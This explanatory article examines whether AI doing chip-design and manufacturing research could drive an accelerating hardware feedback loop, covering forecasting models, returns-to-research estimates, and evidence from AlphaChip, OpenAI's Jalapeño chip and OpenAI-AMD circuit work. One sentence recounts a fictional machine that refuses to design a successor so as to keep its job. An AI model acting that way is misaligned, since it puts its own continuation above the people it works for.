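# Will AI speed up chip design enough to create a hardware feedback loop?

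## What the chip-technology loop is and where the idea came from

The chip-technology loop is a proposed feedback process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do research that improves computer chips. Developers then train and run more capable AI on the improved chips, and that AI does the next round of chip research. If each round took less time than the last, computing hardware and AI could both advance much faster than they have under human engineers. Forecasters disagree about whether that would happen, when the loop would start and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

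### One turn of the loop

Suppose an AI system takes over the work of a chip design team. It chooses the new chip's arithmetic units, memory and connections, writes the design in code, tests it in simulation and works out where everything goes on the silicon, starting with the large blocks (a step called floorplanning). The company then sends the finished design to a chip factory, or fab (a step called tape-out). The fab prints the design onto silicon wafers layer by layer, and the finished chips go into data centres. There they supply compute, the computing power available to train and run AI, which researchers count in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). A developer with more compute can train a better model, run more copies of its existing model, or run those copies faster. Any of these adds to the research effort available for the next chip.

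Design is only one part of chip research, and different companies do the rest. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories. Its engineers use design software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. TSMC in Taiwan is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Its researchers develop new process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology such as TSMC's 3-nanometre process. A new node typically packs more transistors (the switches that do a chip's computing) into the same area. The foundries depend on toolmakers, above all the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. An AI that "designs better chips" might be doing the work of any of these firms.

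### Three loops and their expected order

Better chips raise hardware efficiency, which is how much computation a dollar of chips delivers. Software also improves, so models of AI progress need a way to combine the two. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, uses effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If 2025 software gets ten times as much out of each operation as 2020 software did, one operation in 2025 counts as ten in 2020.

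Effective compute can therefore grow through better software, better chips or simply more chips. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe a feedback loop for each. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data, and the central case is an AI company whose research staff are all AI systems. In the chip-technology loop, AI does all the cognitive work in the research departments of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and their peers, so the same number of factories makes better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and even mine the raw materials, which increases the number of chips. The line between technology and production is a little blurred, since a better manufacturing process can also produce more chips by raising the share that work on each wafer. As a rough test,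 a gain that needs new fabs belongs to the production loop.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, chip research next and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can watch their own staff do it and generate their own training data. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge is held by specialists outside AI companies, who pass it from master to apprentice, so models have little to learn from. The tasks are also more varied than in software, and testing a new manufacturing step often requires a physical experiment, so automatic feedback is scarce. Production comes last because it involves physical work all along the supply chain, and robotics has progressed slowly.

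Some of these obstacles will probably last longer than others. A chip company could record its specialists at work or train a model on its own archives. The need for experiments looks harder to remove, but it affects chip design less than manufacturing research. A designer can check much of a new chip in simulation before tape-out, while a process engineer has to run wafers. AI will therefore probably take over design work well before it takes over research at TSMC or ASML, and the chip-technology loop may start in some parts of the industry before others. Design improvements also feed back sooner. A fab can often start printing a new design without delay, but ASML has to build an improved machine and install it in a fab before the machine can print anything.

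The order matters because the software loop would still be running when the chip-technology loop began. The software loop is also faster, since its main delay is the few months it takes to train a new model. Forethought thinks that even if AI automated both kinds of research on the same day, software could account for the vast majority of the progress that followed. The chip-technology loop therefore matters most if software improvement alone slows down before it has gone very far.

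### From Good to the "speed explosion"

The idea of machines that design their successors goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965) reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities "could design even better machines". He called the result an intelligence explosion. Good did not separate hardware from software, but he plainly had hardware in mind too. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job, and replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". His argument implies that machines would keep improving, but not how quickly.

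Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, supplied the speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the observation that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every four years. He assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and then let artificial computer scientists join the human ones. Write *c* for the size of the whole community, with the human community at the start counting as 1, and *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

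dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here *R* is yearly spending on artificial scientists, and *A* is about 0.173, the value that gives a four-year doubling when *c* stays at 1. Cheaper computing buys more researchers for the same money (the upper equation), and more researchers make computing cheaper faster (the lower equation), so *c* goes to infinity at a finite date. If *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, and the date is about four and a half years away. With a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth in researchers comes from falling prices.

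Solomonoff did not believe the infinite result. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations break down near that point, and he identified the endless exponential fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption. He concluded instead that the research community might grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

In Solomonoff's equations, better chips increase the number of AI researchers. They could also make each researcher faster, an idea Yudkowsky (1996) published in a web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, named this version the "speed explosion" to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion. He quotes Yudkowsky's premise: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." A subjective year is a year as the researcher experiences it, so a researcher running on a chip twice as fast gets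 through two of them in one calendar year.

The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into four calendar years. The first ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain in speed, would take all but the last day and a half.

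This result assumes, first, that research effort is the only input and every doubling requires the same amount of it, and second, that no step in the cycle takes a fixed amount of time. The second assumption is easy to test with made-up numbers. Suppose manufacturing takes up half a year of the original two, and faster thinking doesn't shorten it.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ten doublings in all |
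|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers work at constant speed | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 20 years |
| Researchers speed up with their chips | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | just under 4 years |
| The same, with half a year of manufacturing in each doubling | 2 years | 1.25 years | 0.88 years | 0.69 years | about 8 years |

With the fixed six-month delay, progress no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. Doublings speed up but never take less than six months, so progress settles into a steep exponential. The longer the delay, the lower the loop's maximum speed.

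Chalmers accepted that physics rules out the infinite version, but thought the argument still gave some reason to expect both speed and intelligence to approach whatever limits physics sets. He was more doubtful about using hardware to predict when AI would arrive, because he thought the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms.

### The FOOM debate and after

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over self-improving AI in a series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" refers to an AI rapidly improving its own capabilities. Hanson pointed out that tools have always helped people make better tools, but he argued that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. His example was Douglas Engelbart,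 the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team produced remarkable prototypes, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, a description that fits the chip industry well.

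The exchange also produced the distinction that matters most for judging AI's present role in chip design. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, separated the weak feedback of using better computers from the strong feedback of running on them. He was answering a commenter who had objected that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) already feeds on itself. Yudkowsky asked how much the pace of progress would change if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He guessed that it would hardly change, with each doubling taking perhaps seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. But if the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they make, giving them chips six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times as fast, as seen from outside.

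The Intel figures were guesses, as Yudkowsky said. A reader replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky thought that clusters of old machines could do it, but he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. The strong case also required the generous assumption that robots, sensors, investors and customers would all speed up along with the engineers. Hanson called the model extremely stark and complained that it left out standard elements of even the simplest growth models. He added that factors can encourage one another in a loop without growth accelerating.

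Five years later, Yudkowsky (2013) revisited the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and gave up part of it. He repeated the calculation with an eighteen-month doubling, which reaches infinity after 36 months, and called it naive. He kept the qualitative point that faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. If the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to cancel the feedback, he argued, then human engineers working at constant speed should have made less than exponential progress, but they had not. This argument holds only to the extent that the effort behind the historical trend was constant, and Yudkowsky himself notes that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of chips. He answered that computing power had doubled faster than the investment did. The strength of the loop depends on how much faster, which is an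 empirical question.

He also considered whether fast thinkers would end up waiting for slow experiments. Doubling the speed of every astronomer, he wrote, would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he observed that most laboratories close overnight so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that thinking is the scarce resource in most fields and equipment in only a few. Fabs, however, run day and night, so chip research that needs time on production equipment looks more like astronomy, which counts against the loop.

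By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He thought better algorithms would matter more, and that an AI would spread onto existing hardware rather than wait for a factory to produce a new generation of chips. He expected it to turn to chip factories only if every other route to self-improvement had stalled. That is also the case in which Forethought finds the chip-technology loop important.

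Recent models all include hardware but differ on what it can do. Davidson's 2023 model simulates hardware research alongside software research and rising spending on training. It predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs by economic value and AI that can do them all, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Forethought judged in a 2025 paper that the chip-technology loop would more likely than not accelerate even by itself. Epoch AI, the research group that coded Davidson's model and released it as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, published its own economic model, GATE, in 2025. In GATE, compute grows with investment, and expanding it quickly costs extra.

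## How much chip progress extra research buys

Davidson's model, Forethought's estimates and GATE all treat research in nearly the same way. More effort makes a technology improve faster, but each improvement uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. They developed it to explain productivity in whole economies and later applied it to single technologies such as chips.

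### The research equation

In *GATE* (2025), chips improve according to this equation:

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ

- H is hardware efficiency. It starts at 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip delivers for its price.
- I is research input, which starts at $100 billion a year.
- λ (lambda) is the response of growth to extra research. If λ is 1, twice the research gives twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it gives only 1.4 times the growth rate, because teams working at the same time get in one another's way.
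- φ (phi) is the speed at which good ideas run out. If φ is 0.5, each doubling of H divides the growth rate by 1.4.
- θ (theta) is a constant that makes the equation match the growth seen today, about 27.5% a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the world spends a fixed amount on chips. When H doubles, the same money buys twice the compute, which runs twice as many AI researchers. Research input then rises in proportion to H, so H can take the place of I:

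growth rate of H ∝ H^(λ − φ)

The loop accelerates when λ/φ is greater than 1, because the exponent is then positive and every improvement raises the growth rate. If the ratio is less than 1, every improvement lowers the growth rate.

The ratio λ/φ, called the returns to research, is the number of times chip efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Doubling research input (I) multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 2^λ, and doubling efficiency (H) divides it by 2^φ. After research input doubles, H can therefore double λ/φ times before growth falls back to its old rate. If λ/φ is 3, doubling the number of researchers eventually makes chips eight times as efficient. Those chips can run eight times as many AI researchers, so the next round of improvement goes faster.

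Software research follows an equation of the same form with its own return. The two loops share a workforce, because the number of AI researchers depends on effective compute, which both kinds of research raise. If the return is 0.7 for chips and 0.5 for software, neither loop would accelerate alone. But doubling the researchers in both fields gives 0.7 of a doubling in hardware and 0.5 of a doubling in software. Together these make 1.2 doublings of effective compute, which more than doubles the researchers again. The returns add, so the combined loop accelerates if their sum is greater than 1.

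This makes the test for chips much easier to pass. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate of about 1.2 for the software return, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Even at the bottom of that range, chips would have to contribute only a little over 0.6.

### What the history of chips implies

The best-known evidence on chip research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper treats this as a clear case of falling research productivity, which might suggest that a feedback loop driven by chip research would soon fade.

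The same 18-fold increase in researchers in fact implies a high return. Bloom and colleagues describe Moore's law as a doubling of chip density every two years, which makes about 22 doublings between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s. The number of researchers doubled a little over four times in that period. Density was growing about as fast at the end as at the beginning, so the return was about five doublings of density per doubling of researchers. Each doubling of density took about 14% more researchers than the one before. If hardware efficiency doubles along with density, each doubling in an automated loop would supply 100% more researchers.

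Density is only a stand-in for what AI developers care about. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full version of the 2023 study, Davidson estimated the return for FLOP per dollar. He divided its growth rate by the growth rate of cumulative research spending, which is everything the industry had spent on research up to a given year, adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Yearly growth in cumulative research | Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | Return |
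|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

Davidson took 5.2, the figure for GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI models), as the best estimate of the current return. This agrees well with the density calculation, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Davidson's spending figures come from Bloom and colleagues' data.

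The return may be lower than 5 because Davidson credits the whole fall in the price of computation to research, although some of it presumably came from making chips in larger volumes. It is also unclear which research to count. Semiconductor companies spend $70 billion to $80 billion a year on research in Davidson's figures, but they rely on work in electronics and materials science too, where budgets are larger. If those budgets grew faster than the chip industry's own, the true return is lower than 5.

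Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the answer. The return would have been 1 only if research input had grown as fast as FLOP per dollar, about 28% a year since 2006 instead of 5.4%. An accounting error is unlikely to have hidden that much research.

The fall in the return on research since 2008, from about 7 to about 4, matters more. Slower growth in spending explains part of the slowdown in chip progress, but the equation already accounts for that. In the model, Davidson assumes that the return keeps falling and approaches zero near the physical limits.

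### Where AI enters each model

In Davidson's model, AI takes over chip research one task at a time. The model ranks AI systems by the share of all cognitive work they can do, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. That share rises as developers train AI systems with more effective compute, and AI labour adds to human labour in chip research.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that spending on human chip research will also grow, by about 17% a year once investors recognise what advanced AI is worth, compared with about 4% a year in the two decades to 2020. At a return of 5.2, hardware efficiency would eventually grow by 88% a year and double about every nine months. Reaching that rate would take more than ten years, because cumulative research already includes decades of work and so responds slowly to faster spending. A large workforce of AI researchers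 could shorten the wait by suddenly increasing research effort. Before allowing for bottlenecks, Davidson finds that AI's contribution becomes significant compared with rising human investment when AI has automated about a quarter of cognitive tasks. By full automation, hardware efficiency could double within months.

Forethought considers only the period after AI has taken over all the cognitive work. Its researchers estimate about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop would then accelerate by itself, and about a 75% chance that chips and software together would.

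*GATE* does not model AI doing chip research. Epoch AI used total spending as the research input so that it would not have to track human and AI labour separately. In the model, AI helps chip research only indirectly, by automating work across the economy, which raises output and lets the model's planner spend more on research. If Nvidia replaced its engineers with AI that did ten times the work at the same cost, chip progress in the model would stay the same unless the user changed the settings.

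The default settings are λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.0769, which give a return of about 1.8 on money. Epoch AI got λ by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. The 0.4 is an estimate of how progress on the chess program Stockfish responded to extra human effort, and the 0.35 means that 10% more money buys only about 3.5% more research labour. For φ, Epoch AI divided 0.4 by Davidson's 5.2, so the return of 1.8 is Davidson's figure multiplied by 0.35. That discount looks doubtful because Davidson had already measured research in dollars, so the conversion from money to labour seems to be counted twice.

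Even a return of 1.8 doesn't guarantee acceleration in *GATE*, because research budgets may not rise in proportion to hardware efficiency. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of efficiency would have to raise research spending by at least 46%. While people still do some essential tasks, output may not grow enough to support that increase. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, unlimited labour for a third of all tasks multiplies total output by only 2.25.

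The models also differ in λ, which affects the loop's speed even where they agree on the return. Suppose the return is 5 in every case and research input suddenly rises tenfold, starting from today's growth of 27.5% a year.

| λ | Growth rate just after the increase | Time to double at that rate | Rise in the growth rate with each further doubling of H in an automated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 (*GATE*'s default) | 38% a year | 22 months | 8% |
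| 0.4 (the Stockfish estimate) | 69% a year | 12 months | 25% |
| 1 (researchers never get in one another's way) | 275% a year | 3 months | 74% |

A loop with a low λ can pass the acceleration test by a wide margin and still speed up so slowly that it reaches physical limits before it has dramatic effects. The historical return is weak evidence about which row is right, because it determines only the ratio of λ to φ. Forecasters who agree that the return is about 5 can therefore disagree widely about how much a large AI workforce would achieve in its first few years.

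### Thinking, equipment and experiments

The most serious objection to using the historical return is that it counts all research spending equally, whether on test wafers or engineers' salaries, but AI multiplies only the engineers' thinking. If laboratories and equipment don't grow as well, doubling the number of AIs doing research falls well short of doubling research input.

A standard formula for research input is T^a · E^(1−a), where T is thinking, E is equipment and experiments, and *a* is the share of the effect that comes from thinking. If E stays fixed while T grows in proportion to H, the return on thinking alone is *a* times the full return. At a full return of 5, the loop accelerates by itself only if *a* is more than 20%. That threshold rises to about 23% at the 4.3 that Davidson found for 2008–2018, and to about 55% at GATE's 1.8.

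Davidson and colleagues assume a share of 60%, which cuts the return from about 5 to about 3. They then raise the return because developers can also use better chips to train more capable models, which get more research done per copy. They estimate that doubling training compute makes each unit of compute used to run the model at least twice as productive. Doubling hardware efficiency would then quadruple the research effort, which brings the return to about 6. They lower this to about 4 because the easy improvements will be gone by the time AI takes over the research, and lower it further in deference to experts who think current chip technology is close to its limits. They still expect the return to be comfortably above 1.

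The 60% is an assumption and the adjustment for capability is a rough guess, but the argument could hold even if either is far off. Without any capability adjustment, a return of 4.3 and a share of 60% still give about 2.6. The 65% probability seems low next to these figures, and presumably reflects doubts about the whole method. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note, and their probabilities leave out regulation and other human obstacles. They also point out that the loops tend to fail together. If extra compute stops making AI more capable, or if more intelligence doesn't help much with research, both the chip and software loops weaken. This may be why adding the software loop raises their probability by only ten percentage points.

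The formula itself is harder to defend because it allows enough thinking to make up for any shortage of experiments. In principle, a million AI engineers with one test line could match any laboratory. That seems wrong for process research, which depends on running wafers. Davidson's model includes this kind of bottleneck for the wider economy, where even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if equipment and technology are held fixed. If chip research had a similar ceiling, automation would give it one large boost, and further acceleration would require more laboratories or experiments that reveal more per wafer.

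Some kinds of research would reach such a ceiling sooner than others. Much of the equipment for chip design is computers that run simulations, and these get cheaper as chips improve, so E would grow along with T. Manufacturing research also needs test lines and lithography machines, which don't get cheaper in the same way. None of the three models separates design from manufacturing research, although AI will probably automate design first. In that case, *a* would at first be only the share of progress that comes from thinking about design, and the loop might fall short of the threshold until AI could do manufacturing research as well.

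### Newer models

Recent theoretical work has focused on how the feedback loops combine. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one makes the others more productive, and an economy in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation with all software research automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth still becomes infinite within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In this model, even a little automation outside software could matter a great deal, because it adds to a software loop that is already close to the threshold for explosive growth.

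*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) does not include chips in its model, but lists separate software, hardware and data sectors as a future extension. The 2025 estimates from Forethought and Epoch AI both start from Davidson's figure of 5.2. Much of the modelling therefore still depends on one set of historical spending data.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth that approaches infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can also be faster than exponential, and keep accelerating, without ever becoming infinite. The path an intelligence explosion follows depends heavily on its generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the loop. The acceleration test leaves out generation time because it assumes that a better chip adds to research as soon as someone invents it.

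## How much AI speeds up chip design today

Design takes up much of each cycle of the chip-technology loop. A high-performance chip on a leading process node usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. AI developers and chip companies now report much shorter times, and some also report better circuits.

### Faster, cheaper and better design

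AI can bring tape-out forward, save engineers' hours or make the finished chip better, and companies describe all three as "speeding up chip design". Only a better chip raises hardware efficiency directly.

An earlier tape-out delivers an improvement sooner but doesn't make it larger. It also doesn't necessarily make new chips appear more often, because companies overlap their projects. OpenAI was already working on the second and third generations of its Jalapeño chip before it deployed the first, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The interval between generations depends partly on how many design teams a company can afford and when foundries offer a new process. A shorter design time still helps the feedback loop, because a more capable AI can then influence the next chip sooner.

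The hours AI saves lead to better chips only if the company uses them for more research. How much better the chips become then depends on the returns to research. If the company cuts spending instead, it gets the same chip for less money.

Engineers judge a design by its power, performance and area (PPA). A smaller circuit leaves room for more circuits on the same silicon, and one that uses less power lets a data centre with a fixed electricity supply do more work.

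### AlphaChip and its critics

The longest dispute about AI in chip design concerns floorplanning. *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., *Nature*, 2021) described a Google floorplanning system, later named AlphaChip. It positions macros, which are large blocks such as memories. A good floorplan keeps connected parts close together, because long wires waste power and delay signals, but it must also leave enough room for the wires.

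AlphaChip works as follows:

1. The software divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the small logic cells into clusters.
2. A neural network takes in the list of components and connections and chooses a grid position for one macro. It then places the next macro, and continues until it has placed them all.
3. A conventional algorithm arranges the clusters of logic cells around the macros.
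4. The software scores the whole layout with a quick estimate of wire length, congestion (too many wires in one place) and density (too many components in one place).
5. The network receives this score as its reward, and training makes the choices that led to good scores more likely.

The score is a proxy, because measuring a layout's real timing and power means running the full design software, which is too slow to do after every attempt. Google also trained the network on 20 blocks from its own AI chips, called TPUs, so that it could apply what it had learned to a new block. According to the *Nature* paper, AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those that took engineers months.

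Google has used AlphaChip in its products. In *How AlphaChip Transformed Computer Chip Design* (2024), Goldie and Mirhoseini reported that it laid out 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, 15 of the v5p and 25 of the next generation, Trillium. The wires in its layouts were on average 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than those in the engineers' layouts.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, got much worse results from Google's system in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They reconstructed parts missing from Google's public code and ran it on openly available designs. Google's system generally did worse than simulated annealing, a 1980s method that tries random changes and mostly keeps the helpful ones, and worse than a commercial tool from Cadence. The Cadence tool finished in minutes or a couple of hours, while Google's code took more than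 a day. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, used these results in *The False Dawn* (2023) to argue that Google's method was slower and worse than existing tools, and that the *Nature* paper left out details needed to check it.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), pointing out that the San Diego team had not pre-trained the system, had used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many GPUs, and had stopped before training levelled off. They added that the test designs used older process nodes than Google's chips, and that Markov's employer sells competing software. In 2024 *Nature* removed the warning it had attached to Google's paper in 2023, and published an addendum in which Google stressed pre-training and released a pre-trained model. Cheng and colleagues then updated their assessment to include pre-training,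 a newer process node and a stronger version of annealing, and AlphaChip still did not perform best.

The complaint about pre-training was fair for the 2023 tests, but the update weakens it considerably. However, nobody outside Google can rerun the comparison on TPU blocks, where AlphaChip may well do better. Google's published TPU figures don't show whether it beats the best commercial tool there, because they compare it only with engineers.

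Whether Google or its critics are right makes only a limited difference to the chip-technology loop. If Google is right, AI made the wires in some blocks of a chip about 6% shorter. The saving in the chip's total power would be smaller, since much of the power goes into computation and memory. If the critics are right, ordinary software had already automated most of this step. In both cases, people still had to choose the architecture, write the design and verify it. The recent evidence about language models is more relevant because these models can work on those tasks too.

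### Jalapeño's nine months

The strongest case so far is Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI developed with Broadcom for inference (running trained models). OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Compared with HotHardware's two to three years, that is about three to four times as fast. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”！AI自己设计，9个月流片* (2026), gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time, which would make OpenAI two to three times as fast.

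The comparison also depends on the start date used. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. OpenAI's nine months must therefore have started around February 2025, after the company had spent some time building a team and presumably discussing what to build. If the usual two to three years "from concept" includes this early work, the speed-up falls to between 1.5 and a little over 2 times.

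OpenAI's models account for only part of that speed. The company lists three reasons: close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and the use of its models in parts of design and optimisation. Shilov (2026) notes in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that Broadcom also shortens the cycle by reusing its own logic across custom chips for different customers. The head of OpenAI's hardware programme, Richard Ho, had spent almost nine years on Google's TPUs and co-authored the AlphaChip paper. Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending and pragmatic design choices.

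Jalapeño was also easier to design because it doesn't have to train models or run software written for older chips, so its designers could start afresh and simplify the memory and network. Its purpose may have helped less than early coverage suggested, though. Shan and colleagues reject the idea that OpenAI tailored the chip to its own models. They watched it run several models from other developers, and OpenAI also got the video game *Doom* working on it.

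The models available for most of the design work were from 2025, and OpenAI started with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. These models seem unlikely to have been the main reason for a twofold or threefold speed-up. Much more capable models have appeared since the tape-out, so Jalapeño is also a poor guide to what AI can do now.

Jalapeño is also a good chip, but its overall performance is weak evidence of how much AI contributed. In OpenAI's tests on three public models, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the runs, think Nvidia's newer Rubin is the right comparison because both chips use the latest generation of memory. They found the two almost equal on cost, although OpenAI had not yet added a common technique for generating text faster. Most of Jalapeño's advantage over Blackwell probably comes from its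 architecture and newer components, so finding AI's share requires looking at individual circuits.

### What the models changed in the circuits

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, OpenAI reported that AI had made the circuits that multiply matrices 10% smaller and those that process lists of numbers in parallel 8% smaller. In November OpenAI published more detail, and results from a collaboration with the chip designer AMD, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 explains the method in *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*.

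The models rewrite register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what a circuit does in each tick of the chip's clock. Conventional software turns this code into logic gates and simplifies them, but largely keeps the engineer's division of work between ticks. A language model can change that division. For example, a circuit that adds 16 products one after another needs 15 steps in a row. If it instead adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs until one total remains, it does the same number of additions in four rounds. The designer also has to decide after which rounds to store intermediate results, and each choice affects area, power and speed.

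Such changes can easily break a chip. A multiplier that delivers its answer one tick early may cause an error if the next circuit still reads it at the old time. So in the AMD project, Synopsys design software checked that each rewritten block still behaved correctly, then estimated its power, performance and area.

| Design | Reported gain | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| A Jalapeño multiplier | about 15% less cell area, and one clock tick instead of two | working silicon |
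| A Jalapeño adder | about 15% less cell area at the same speed | area calculated by design software |
| Jalapeño's vector units | about 13% less cell area | OpenAI's estimate |
| Jalapeño's matrix units | about 10% less cell area | OpenAI's estimate |
| Blocks of AMD's flagship GPU | up to 14% better PPA | some changes sent to the fab, others planned for later versions |
| Key blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | single-digit percentage improvement in PPA | AMD has confirmed the gain |

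The 13% for the vector units is higher than the 8% from Hot Chips, perhaps because the 13% figure counts only logic cells. The AMD result is more impressive because AMD's engineers had already spent years optimising those blocks. Ferreira (2026) also reports in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* that the project completed about a year of development in less than five months, which would make this part of the work at least 2.4 times as fast.

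These are improvements in quality, so they raise hardware efficiency directly, but by less than it may seem. If matrix units shrink by 10%, a designer can fit 11% more of them into the same space. Even on the generous assumption that the whole chip then delivers 11% more computation per dollar, the gain equals about five months of normal progress at the 28% a year that Davidson found for GPUs. If AMD's 14% applied to an entire GPU, it would equal about six and a half months.

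The true figures are lower. OpenAI and AMD have not said how the 14% divides between power, speed and area, and the figure describes selected blocks, not a finished GPU. Some of the gain may also disappear when engineers lay out the circuit, because a design with fewer gates can need longer wires. For the feedback loop to accelerate, AI would have to keep finding gains like these, including in the memory and connections that often limit an AI chip more than its arithmetic does.

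Earlier AI systems had also improved arithmetic circuits, but they did not transform the whole chip. Nvidia reported in 2022 that its PrefixRL system had designed adders up to 25% smaller than those from a leading commercial tool at the same speed, and that its Hopper GPUs contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and test changes to code, removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU, which reduced the circuit's size and power use. DeepMind reported that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve did not make that TPU better than it would otherwise have been. It did show that a language model could make a correct change to a heavily optimised circuit. The AMD changes go further because they improved on what engineers and their usual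 tools had achieved.

### Design agents and the work of verification

Most engineers will get AI through the companies that already sell them design software. Synopsys described a first prototype of AI agents for chip design in *Synopsys Announces Expanding AI Capabilities for its Leading EDA Solutions* (2025). By January 2026, an AMD executive had credited Synopsys's AI tools with shortening design times and making engineers more productive, but the announcement included no figures (Synopsys, 2026). Cadence launched its own agent in February 2026 and advertised up to ten times the productivity on tasks such as writing and testing design code.

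These are sellers' claims, mainly about saved labour. A tenfold speedup on one task can also have a modest effect on a project. If the task takes a fifth of the engineers' time, the speedup saves 18% of their hours. A TSMC manager gave a more concrete example in September 2025, saying that AI software from Cadence and Synopsys took about five minutes to solve a design problem that took an engineer two days. The software also found better solutions. However, the rest of the project still takes as long as before.

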